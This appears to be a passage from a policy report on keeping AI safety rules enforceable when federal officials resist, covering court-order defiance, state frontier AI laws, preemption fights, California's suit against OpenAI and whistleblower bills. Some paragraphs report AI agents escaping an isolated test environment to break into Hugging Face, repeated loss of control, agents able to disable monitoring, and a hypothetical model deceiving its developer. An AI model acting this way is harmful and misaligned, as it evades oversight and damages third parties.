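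In April 2026 a divided D.C. Circuit panel told Chief Judge Boasberg to end his contempt inquiry. Lederman (2026), in *Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove*, argued that senior Justice Department officials had plotted to disable judicial review and that the panel had effectively condoned it. The full court heard the case for three hours on 29 September and often seemed deeply skeptical of the government's position, but gave no date for a ruling.

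Brett Shumate argued for the government that investigating crimes is a job for prosecutors, not judges. That separation protects defendants in ordinary cases, but here the prosecutor would work for the department whose conduct is in question. The administration says that Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, was responsible for the transfer. Boasberg has not been able to question the people involved and decide for himself, and eighteen months after the flights the courts were still considering whether he could.

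### The return of Kilmar Abrego Garcia

In 2019 an immigration judge barred the government from deporting Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, finding that he would probably face persecution there. The administration deported him there anyway in March 2025 (Balls & Strikes, *The Trump Justice Department Is Way Too Comfortable Violating Court Orders*, 2026). It later conceded that the removal was illegal but said it could not bring him back.

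In April 2025 the Supreme Court held that a trial judge had properly required the government to "facilitate" his release. Senior officials kept saying publicly that he would never return. The judge, Paula Xinis, demanded evidence of what they had done to free him and found a "willful and bad faith refusal" to provide it. In June the government flew him back to face criminal charges in Tennessee.

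*Remedies for a Constitutional Crisis* (Baude, Bray and Levy, 2026) treats the case as evidence of both the weakness and the strength of courts. The government resisted for weeks but eventually did what the judges had ordered. The charges, which the paper finds questionable, probably made it easier for the government to bring him back without appearing to give in.

The word "facilitate" may have helped avoid a confrontation. A vague order lets an unwilling government comply slowly, whereas an order to return him by Friday would have forced it to obey or openly refuse. Bradley and Siegel think the justices chose qualifications that made defiance less likely. If judges ask for less when they expect resistance, even a good record of compliance makes their control over the executive look stronger than it is.

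### How many orders, and how serious

In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the administration had been accused of defying or frustrating the courts in 57 of 165 lawsuits it had lost, about a third. Although these are accusations rather than findings, Baude and colleagues consider the overall picture accurate. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2025), whose count runs to March 2026, found 34 cases in which judges raised concerns about noncompliance, excluding the recent wave of habeas suits.

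Violations are much more numerous in habeas cases. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, published a list of 96 orders that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had violated in 74 cases (Reason, 2026). He later cut the list to 66 cases and then added 77 more. *1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) gives the latest total from a nationwide tracker run by Lawfare, a website about law and national security.

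| Count | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, July 2025 | Lawsuits the administration had lost | Accusations of noncompliance in 57 of 165 |
| Just Security, March 2026 | Cases outside the habeas wave | Judges' concerns in 34 |
| Judge Schiltz, early 2026 | Habeas cases in Minnesota | 210 violated orders in 143 cases |
| Lawfare, December 2026 | Habeas cases nationwide | Violations in at least 1,444 cases |

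*Tracking Habeas Cases* (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026), a project of the newsroom ProPublica, counts 100,793 habeas cases filed by immigrants by 1 December. Lawfare's total is about one case in 70. The true rate is probably higher, because some of those cases never produced an order to violate and because the New Jersey review found several times as many violations per case. But New Jersey was one of the worst-affected districts, so its rate would be too high for the whole country.

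The violations vary widely in seriousness. In April, when Lawfare's list had 300 cases, the most common problem was a missing or late document, found in 143. Officials released detainees late in 110 cases, by anywhere from a few hours to weeks. In eight cases, they deported someone whom a judge had ordered them not to deport. Lawfare's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* includes a case only after a person has checked that a judge found a violation of a specific order, so it leaves out cases in which the government merely annoyed a judge.

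In almost all of the 300 cases the government eventually complied, usually after the judge issued another order or threatened contempt. One detainee, Alberto Castaneda Mondragon, was in a Minnesota hospital with a fractured skull, in restraints and under ICE guard. A judge ordered his release on 23 January and told the government to confirm it by the 26th, but heard nothing. At 1 p.m. on the 28th the judge threatened a contempt hearing unless he had an assurance of release by 2 p.m. The government sent two letters that day, which apparently satisfied the judge.

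### The administration's answer

The Justice Department denies that it disobeys courts. In a misconduct complaint against Boasberg, one of its officials wrote that the administration "has always complied with all court orders". Baude and colleagues call this a gross overstatement, but in making the claim the official conceded that defying an order would be wrong. *4,400 Court Rulings Tossed ICE Imprisonments Since October* reports that a department spokeswoman, Natalie Baldassarre, blamed "rogue judges" for the habeas caseload. She said that officials' compliance with orders would not be a concern if the judges followed the law.

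The administration's supporters argue that district judges are exceeding their powers. At a Senate hearing, one senator accused them of imposing their policy preferences on 340 million Americans. One of the senator's examples was a trade court's ruling against the president's tariffs, but the Supreme Court later ruled against those tariffs too. The Washington Examiner's *Endangering Article III* calls the scale of judicial opposition to the president unprecedented.

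Partisanship does not explain most of that opposition. Shaw (2025) testified to the Senate in June 2025 that the administration had lost 80.4 percent of the time before district judges appointed by Democrats and 72.2 percent before those appointed by Republicans. She attributed part of this losing record to the volume of the administration's actions. The president had issued 157 executive orders by 24 May 2025, almost as many as President Biden issued in four years.

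The government has a better argument about particular orders. It won most of its early emergency requests to the Supreme Court, which suggests that some district judges went too far. In one deportation case, a judge found that officials had violated his order to give people a meaningful chance to object, and the Supreme Court later declared his finding unenforceable. But appeals let a government challenge a bad order without disobeying it.

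Workload also explains some violations. The chief federal prosecutor in Minnesota said the cases had put an "enormous burden" on his lawyers. Pompilio and Wittes accept that the strain caused many errors, but they find the government's explanations harder to believe when hundreds of similar violations appear side by side. The administration also decided how many people to arrest and how many lawyers to assign to the resulting cases.

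The administration has been more careful with the Supreme Court. During the 2025 arguments in *Trump v. CASA*, the solicitor general, who represents the government before the Court, promised five justices that the government would respect the Court's judgments and opinions. Baude and colleagues call this perhaps the broadest such concession in American history. The promise had faced few tests by that autumn, because the Court had rarely ruled against the administration, and usually in limited or ambiguous ways. When the Court ruled clearly against the tariffs in 2026, the president replaced them under another law.

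Earlier presidents obeyed decisions that hurt them far more. Harry Truman returned the steel mills he had seized in 1952, though he privately denounced the ruling, and Richard Nixon complied with the 1974 decision that led to his resignation. Both rulings came from the Supreme Court, but a developer that sues today will normally start before a district judge and may need protection for months before the Supreme Court hears the case, if it ever does.

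### What a judge can do

After a violation, a judge can demand documents, question officials under oath and publish findings of fact. Findings are useful even if nobody is punished, because other judges, journalists and members of Congress can rely on them. They can also weaken the presumption of regularity, under which judges assume that officials have acted properly and for the reasons they state, unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Just Security counted 90 cases in which courts distrusted the government's information, and several judges have said that the government can no longer expect this presumption.

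That loss of trust could help an AI developer if officials had banned its product on vague security grounds. But factfinding depends on witnesses who know the facts and are willing to disclose them. In Abrego Garcia's later litigation, Xinis concluded that the ignorance of the government's sixth witness was "planned and purposeful". A higher court can also stop an inquiry, as the appeals panel stopped Boasberg's.

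Civil contempt pressures someone to obey, usually through a fine that grows until they do. A judge in Minnesota fined a government lawyer $500 for each day that a released detainee, Rigoberto Soto Jimenez, went without his identity documents. The New Republic's *Judges Have One Defense Against Trump They (Mostly) Haven’t Used Yet* called this the only formal contempt finding against an official up to that point. Such fines can fall on a lawyer who has no control over the agency holding the documents. Higher courts have also often spared officials from contempt, as the law professor Nicholas Parrillo documented long before 2025.

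Criminal contempt punishes disobedience that has already happened. A judge normally asks federal prosecutors to bring the case, which is unlikely to work if their own department supports the disobedience. The rules let the judge appoint a private lawyer instead, but two Supreme Court justices have criticized the practice. The president can also pardon criminal contempt, though probably not civil contempt, which is meant to make someone obey and ends when they do. Schiltz threatened ICE with criminal contempt in February 2026, according to another report by Reason (2026), but no judge in Lawfare's first 300 cases used it.

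If someone refuses to pay a fine or appear in court, the judge may need the US Marshals Service to compel them. The marshals must by law carry out federal court orders, but the service is part of the Justice Department, and the attorney general supervises it. An administration determined to defy a court could tell the marshals not to act. Judges might then try to revive an old power to summon ordinary citizens to enforce the law, but Baude and colleagues doubt it would help much.

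Judges don't need force to disqualify lawyers who disregard court orders, and one federal court has said that this power could extend to the whole Justice Department, as Just Security explains. Disqualification would hinder a government that wanted a court to punish a developer or dismiss the developer's lawsuit, but it would matter less to an agency content to let the case drag on.

### The limit on nationwide injunctions

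Until 2025, one district judge could block a federal policy for everyone in the country. In *CASA*, a dispute over the president's attempt to restrict birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack this power and that an injunction should go no further than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

There is a good case for the change. City Journal argued before the ruling that the Constitution lets judges decide only actual disputes between particular parties. Opponents of a policy could also file in several districts and needed only one sympathetic judge to block it nationwide. Democrats and Republicans both used this tactic against each other's presidents.

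For AI developers, the ruling means that a competitor's victory may not protect them. Suppose the Commerce Department orders ten companies to withdraw their models, and one wins an injunction. The department can fully obey the injunction and still keep the other nine companies' models off the market until those companies sue. A large developer can afford a lawsuit, but a start-up may run out of money before a court rules.

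After *CASA*, plaintiffs can still bring a class action for everyone in the same position, and the Court did not decide whether judges may still cancel an unlawful agency rule for everybody under the Administrative Procedure Act. But Congress exempted export controls from that Act's judicial review, so that second route would not have helped against an order like the one that took Anthropic's Fable model offline. The habeas cases suggest what happens when many people sue separately. Thousands of people made similar claims before hundreds of judges, and no judge could see the whole pattern until outsiders compiled lists.

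### Which orders are hardest to evade

How easily officials can evade an order depends largely on who holds whatever the judge wants released or changed, and on who can see whether officials have obeyed. Four orders that an AI dispute might produce differ in both respects.

| Order | Who holds the thing ordered | Who can see whether officials obeyed | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop enforcing a ban on a model | The developer | The developer and its customers, at once | Impose a new ban under another law |
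| Release withheld research funds | The government | The recipient, on the day payment is due | Delay, or freeze the money under a new name |
| Resume safety testing | The government, though developers supply the models | Developers can see part of it | Do a little testing, badly |
| Hand over classified test records | The government | Hardly anyone outside it | Withhold some records and not mention them |

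A court order blocking a ban on a model is the hardest for officials to evade because the developer can switch the model back on without their help. To stop the developer, officials would have to act visibly, such as by suing it or threatening its customers. This may partly explain why the administration complied with most of Judge Lin's injunction for Anthropic, though the second designation still kept Claude out of Pentagon contracts.

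An order to release money depends on officials to carry it out, but the recipient knows exactly how much should arrive and can return to court with proof that it hasn't. Judges have caught the government trying to avoid such orders. Just Security lists a disaster agency's "covert" rebranding of a funding freeze and an Agriculture Department letter about food aid that a judge thought officials had written to "feign compliance". Another judge found that officials had declined to request funding for the consumer finance bureau, in violation of an injunction protecting it. These tactics are easy to detect, but the delays they cause can still do damage.

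Compliance with an order to resume safety testing would be harder to check. An agency could assign two junior employees to an old model and truthfully report that testing had resumed. Developers would know whether officials had asked for their newest models, but not whether anyone had tested them properly, and a developer that dislikes being tested would have no reason to complain. A judge would also need a law that requires the testing, and no law has ever required CAISI to do it.

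Classified records are the easiest to withhold. Officials hold the only copies, and the person asking for them may not know what exists. Even without classification, in 33 of Lawfare's first 300 cases officials failed to hand over evidence that judges had ordered them to produce. The government can also argue that disclosing classified records would endanger national security, and judges give that argument great weight. A judge can read the documents privately, or assume that a missing record would have hurt the government's case. That assumption could help a developer challenging a ban, but not a member of the public who wants to know what the tests found.

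The deportation flights show why possession can matter more than the wording of an order. Boasberg's order was a prohibition, like an order to stop enforcing a ban, and the public soon knew that the planes had landed. But the government had the migrants on its planes and could put them beyond his reach within hours. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it gave an agency a copy of its model for testing and then won an order forbidding the agency to share it. If officials passed the copy to a competitor that night, no later order could reliably get it back.

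A judge can make the harder orders easier to check by choosing what to require. Baude and colleagues warn that officials may obey the letter of a precise order and reach the forbidden result another way, while a broad order gives them room to argue about its meaning and may be too unclear to support criminal contempt. One solution is to combine a precise duty with a general ban on achieving that result by other means. Officials can still disobey a precise order. In a social services case that Just Security lists, they missed a 30-day requirement and told the judge they did not intend to do anything about it, but nobody could dispute that they had violated the order.

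For safety testing, a judge could require a named official to file a sworn monthly list of the models the agency had received, the tests it had finished and who ran them. Each developer could file its own list of the models it had submitted, and the judge could compare the two lists without knowing anything about AI. Naming the official would also address a problem in the habeas cases, where judges usually did not learn who was responsible for a violation.

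## State AI laws under federal pressure

Unlike federal judges, who depend on the US marshals, state judges can call on sheriffs and other officers whom the president cannot dismiss. State attorneys general do not work for the president either. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for frontier developers and put their elected attorney general in charge of enforcing it. These laws are the clearest fallback in the United States if federal officials will not act on AI safety. Since December 2025, however, the Trump administration has been trying to get rid of many state AI laws.

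### Three laws on one template

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Only a handful of models now pass the computing threshold, but *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

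A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report serious incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

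The developer also has to follow its own framework, so the state can enforce what was a voluntary promise. However, a developer can promise very little. But SB 53 requires no licence, and a company may release a model as soon as it has published the report, so Californian officials cannot punish a critic by leaving an application unanswered.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315, which Illinois's governor signed in July 2026, adds the most important new requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it is obeying the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no such requirement in the other two laws. The developer must also publish a redacted version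 of the audit report, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
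| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is small. It is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large, and a negligible share for OpenAI or Anthropic. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which became important in 2026.

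SB 53 has a clause worth copying that allows California's emergency office to let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rule also breaks state law, so the state attorney general could enforce the federal standard even after federal officials had stopped doing so. If the federal rule becomes weaker than California's, the office must withdraw the option.

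### The order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He objected to fifty sets of rules and argued that some states were forcing developers to build ideological bias into their models. There is also a democratic argument for his position. Californians elect the legislature that wrote SB 53, but the law affects how companies build models for the other 300 million Americans, who cannot vote for that legislature.

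The order did not cancel any state law, because a president cannot do that alone. Under the Constitution, valid federal statutes and treaties override state law, but a presidential order does so only if it rests on a power that Congress or the Constitution has given the president. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court agreed that the United States had an international duty to comply, but held that the president could not turn that duty into binding domestic law on his own.

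President Trump therefore told his officials to use the powers they did have. The Justice Department was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Two regulators were to look for ways to override state rules, and his advisers were to draft a bill for Congress.

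### Lawsuits against the states

The order suggested that the task force argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce. That argument might appeal to a judge because, on Crowell & Moring's reading, the three laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the developer is based. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument and let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farmers affected were in other states. A law that treats local and out-of-state companies alike is hard to strike down on this ground.

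A free speech challenge is more dangerous to these laws, and a company could bring one without the president's help. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to state opinions about disputed risks. California would answer that it is asking for facts about product safety, as it asks many other manufacturers, and that each developer writes its own framework. California probably has the better argument, but the outcome is uncertain.

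The Justice Department has sided with a company against a state AI law at least once. In August 2026 it backed a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. The department filed a statement of interest, a document that lets the federal government give its views in someone else's lawsuit (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). A federal judge was considering at the time whether to block the law (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026).

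A statement of interest takes the department little effort, because the company does most of the legal work. It also lets officials choose which companies to help. Musk spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024, which is a reason to suspect favouritism but doesn't prove it, since the department may have acted only because it thought the law was invalid. The order's promise to spare child safety laws covered only the bill the president's advisers were to draft and did not restrict the task force.

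In November the department created another task force to coordinate its own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the department's main link to the White House's "Super Intelligence Force". More federal enforcement could meet some of the need that the states are trying to fill. But the task force answers to the president, so it is not a fallback if he does not follow the law.

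### Money and agency rules

The order threatened broadband money from a $42 billion programme that Congress created in 2021 to connect homes without fast internet. It targeted the funds left over after construction. It also told agencies to consider making other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws.

The federal government may attach conditions to grants, within limits. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court also required such conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the grant. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it held that Congress had unconstitutionally coerced states by threatening to take away all their federal Medicaid money, which was worth over 10 percent of an average state's budget.

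Losing broadband money is a much smaller threat. California's share of the programme is about $1.9 billion, less than 1 percent of the state's annual spending, so a court would probably not call its loss coercive. California's better argument is that Congress wrote the programme's conditions and never mentioned AI laws. An agency cannot add a condition that Congress did not authorize. The administration could reply that AI services run over broadband networks and that the statute gives officials discretion over the remaining funds.

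Even if a state is right about the law, it may have to wait for the money while courts decide, and officials have frozen other funds under new names after losing in court. The people who go without are mostly rural households that had nothing to do with SB 53. A governor might reasonably decide that a transparency law is not worth the fight, so the threat could work even if it is unlawful.

The order also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain, in a policy statement, when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI systems to alter "truthful outputs". It told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. A policy statement does not bind states, but a formal rule can if Congress gave the agency power over the subject.

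In 2018, the FCC gave up most of its authority over broadband providers and tried at the same time to stop states from regulating them. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit struck down the blanket ban on state rules because an agency cannot bar states from regulating what the agency itself says it has no power to regulate. An administration that wants little federal regulation of AI would face the same difficulty in blocking state AI laws.

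By July 2026 the administration had a proposal aimed at state laws it considered ideological. The proposal singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that Colorado had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). SB 53 and its two successors do not regulate a model's opinions, so the argument about truthful outputs barely applies to them. In November, eleven months after the order, SB 53 was still in force and New York had opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

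### What Congress could do

Congress can override state AI laws, and supporters of an override have repeatedly tried to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That autumn supporters tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) announced a letter opposing the provision from 36 state attorneys general of both parties, and Congress passed the defence bill without the provision. In its legislative framework of March 2026, the White House again asked Congress to override state AI laws.

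The most serious compromise came from Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the House bill on CAISI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, their June 2026 draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

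The wording of such a ban matters because the federal government may not give orders to state legislatures or officials, a rule known as the anti-commandeering doctrine. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it struck down a federal law that forbade states to legalize sports betting. Congress may regulate companies and displace state laws that interfere, but it may not tell a state what to enact. A ban on state AI laws that did nothing else would be open to challenge under *Murphy*. The Obernolte–Trahan draft is safer because it also sets rules for developers, so a court could read the ban as giving developers a right to follow one national standard.

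Neither the draft nor any other broad AI bill was close to passing in the autumn. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development but had no quick path to a law. *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one about electricity costs. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which makes Congress less likely to pass a bill that only removes state laws.

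### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack its AI agents carried out in July. During a test of their hacking ability, the agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The case is the best test so far of whether a state can act alone against a frontier developer.

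In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and of misleading the public about its safeguards. He alleges that the company missed signs of the escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

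OpenAI replied to California's lawsuit that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singles it out for something every major laboratory has found. It cited detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards, among other steps (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Its complaint about being singled out would be stronger if another developer had caused a comparable break-in and California had ignored it. Still, a company that publishes its failures gives prosecutors more material than one that hides them, and a state that punished only the companies that publish would discourage disclosure.

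Bonta could bring the case without SB 53. The complaint's title page cites two much older and broader laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances, which are activities that interfere with rights the whole community shares. SB 53 fits the attack poorly because it treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. A model's deception can also count, but only if it undermines the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's report in October that internal agents could disable monitoring comes closer to that description than the attack does.

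SB 53's other duties could still apply. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and made misleading statements about safety. SB 53 also penalizes a company for breaking policies that are part of its published framework and for making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can use SB 53 in the same case through the unfair competition law, which covers business conduct that violates other statutes.

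The penalties for unfair competition are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities the state named, the total would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every customer misled, which could make the total far larger. But the court orders Bonta wants are more important than the penalties. He has asked a judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, and give up any profits the practices produced.

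California has shown that it can start such a case without federal help. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later in state court, under state law. The president cannot drop the case, dismiss the prosecutor or pardon the company. If OpenAI disobeyed an order, the judge could fine it, and its headquarters, staff and bank accounts are all within easy reach of the court. Few other states would be in as strong a position against OpenAI.

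Getting information has been harder. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Now that there is a lawsuit, a judge can order OpenAI to produce more, but the company can contest each request. Because OpenAI works for the Pentagon, the federal government could also claim that some records would reveal state secrets. The suit is less than three weeks old, so it will be some time before anyone knows whether California can change how OpenAI tests its models.

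Other states have used general consumer law in the same way. Republican-governed Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June over alleged dangers of ChatGPT and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In October eight states filed separate but coordinated suits in their own courts, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. Such laws are harder for Congress to override than SB 53 because they apply to every business. A ban on laws "targeting the development of AI models" would probably leave them in force, though OpenAI could argue that a nuisance case about how it tests unreleased models has the same effect as a law about AI development.

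### Objections to relying on states

The complaint about conflicting rules is weaker for frontier safety than for AI regulation in general. A developer can satisfy all three reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest, and can use one framework in every state. The Illinois audit adds a cost but does not contradict the other laws. The problem would grow if a fourth state required a test that a fifth prohibited, or if thirty states each required their own audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) already describes an emerging patchwork.

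Congress could set one national standard and let state attorneys general enforce it in court, as it did for children's online privacy in 1998. This would remove the conflict and keep the fallback. The Obernolte–Trahan draft should be judged partly on whether it lets states enforce its duties. If only federal officials could enforce them, then for three years nobody could make a developer obey when those officials chose not to act.

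States also have little technical expertise. California sends incident reports to an office whose main experience is with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and no state has a laboratory that tests frontier models as CAISI does. SB 53 makes developers do most of the work, which keeps the state's costs low but leaves it dependent on what they choose to report. Illinois's auditors should help, but the developer picks and pays them, which gives auditors who want to be hired again a reason to be lenient. The state could reduce this incentive by assigning auditors itself.

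A harder objection is that state officials can also abuse their power, as New York's financial regulator allegedly did against the National Rifle Association. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton, a Republican, investigated the liberal group Media Matters after it criticized Musk's social network X. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking the investigation because it was probably retaliatory. An attorney general who wants to become governor may be tempted to target an unpopular AI company.

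These laws limit how much harm such an official could do. None lets a state block a model's release, and the fines are too low to ruin a large developer. A company can also ask a federal judge to stop a vindictive investigation, and states usually obey federal courts. But the low fines also make the laws easy for a rich company to ignore, and in California and Illinois only the attorney general can sue to collect them. People injured by a model can still sue under ordinary state law. If Illinois's attorney general declines to act against a friend's company, California's may act instead, because the laws cover nearly the same developers. This protection is weaker because the same party governs all three states.

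### What state law cannot reach

SB 53 does not apply to the federal government's own use of AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and its duties fall on developers, not on the agencies that buy from them. California could not have gone much further, because the Supreme Court has barred states from taxing or controlling federal operations since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). The state therefore cannot inspect a Pentagon system or forbid an agency to run it.

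Federal officials can also use a contract to narrow what developers must do. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. Suppose the Pentagon buys a special version of a model and the contract forbids the company to tell anyone about failures. If the model deceives its developer and escapes monitoring, the company could argue that it no longer has to report this to California. This would require no new statute or court ruling, and the state might never learn that the contract existed. The legislature could limit the exception to contracts that Congress has specifically authorized, or at least require developers to disclose when they rely on the exception.

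A state can still refuse to help the federal government. If a federal agency wanted to use a frontier model to watch Californians, *Printz* would bar it from ordering the state's police to operate the system or act on its results. California could also decline to volunteer its records. But the agency could buy much of the same information from data brokers and run the model without the state's permission.

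## Enforcement by private parties and whistleblowers

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November without federal help, but he complained that the company had answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and some redacted messages. The people who know most about an unreleased model work for its developer and may lose their jobs if they talk. Outsiders harmed by a model can also sue if the law gives them the right. Both groups can act without a federal official's permission, so they could keep some pressure on developers if the executive stopped enforcing safety rules.

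### Rules that fail gracefully

In engineering, a system degrades gracefully if it keeps working, less well, after one of its parts fails. *AI policy must fail gracefully*, a May 2026 essay in Asterisk, applies this idea to AI law. It argues that rules should keep part of their force when the executive does not cooperate, and that the people who write them should assume their allies will not always be in power. President Biden's AI order did not meet this standard, because a single signature was enough to revoke all of it.

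*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) draws a similar standard from political theory, that an institution must have backups and no single point of failure. The essay gives two examples of how to meet such a standard: a whistleblower law that lets a worker go to court if officials stall, and technical staff who don't work for the president.

### What the whistleblower bill covers

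Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, so they offer little help to an engineer who sees a model do something dangerous but legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had given him hardly any protection.

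The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats, would forbid a company to fire, threaten or blacklist workers for reporting any of three things:

- a security failure that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology
- a violation of federal law in developing or using AI
- a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

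Workers are protected if they reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. California's SB 53 sets a higher bar for reports of danger, because the risk must meet the law's definition of catastrophic. It also covers fewer people than the federal bill, which covers all current and former employees and contractors. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies, and the final text covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents.

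Its third category is awkwardly worded because it covers a failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. If an engineer raises the alarm before managers have had time to react, the company might argue that nobody has failed to respond yet. A judge would probably read the clause more generously, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

Under the bill, workers may report to their managers, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. The text does not say that the agency must be federal, so California's attorney general should count. The list omits journalists and outside safety researchers, which could matter in cases like a recent dispute at OpenAI. In October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. According to the Associated Press, one of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem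 was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked the company to protect whistleblowers. The bill would protect a conversation with METR only if a court accepted that the evaluator was working for OpenAI and had authority to investigate.

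The bill would not protect government scientists. A CAISI employee who wanted to reveal a suppressed assessment would rely on an older law for federal workers. Complaints under that law go to two agencies, and in early 2025 the president dismissed the head of one and a member of the other.

### One complaint under two kinds of department

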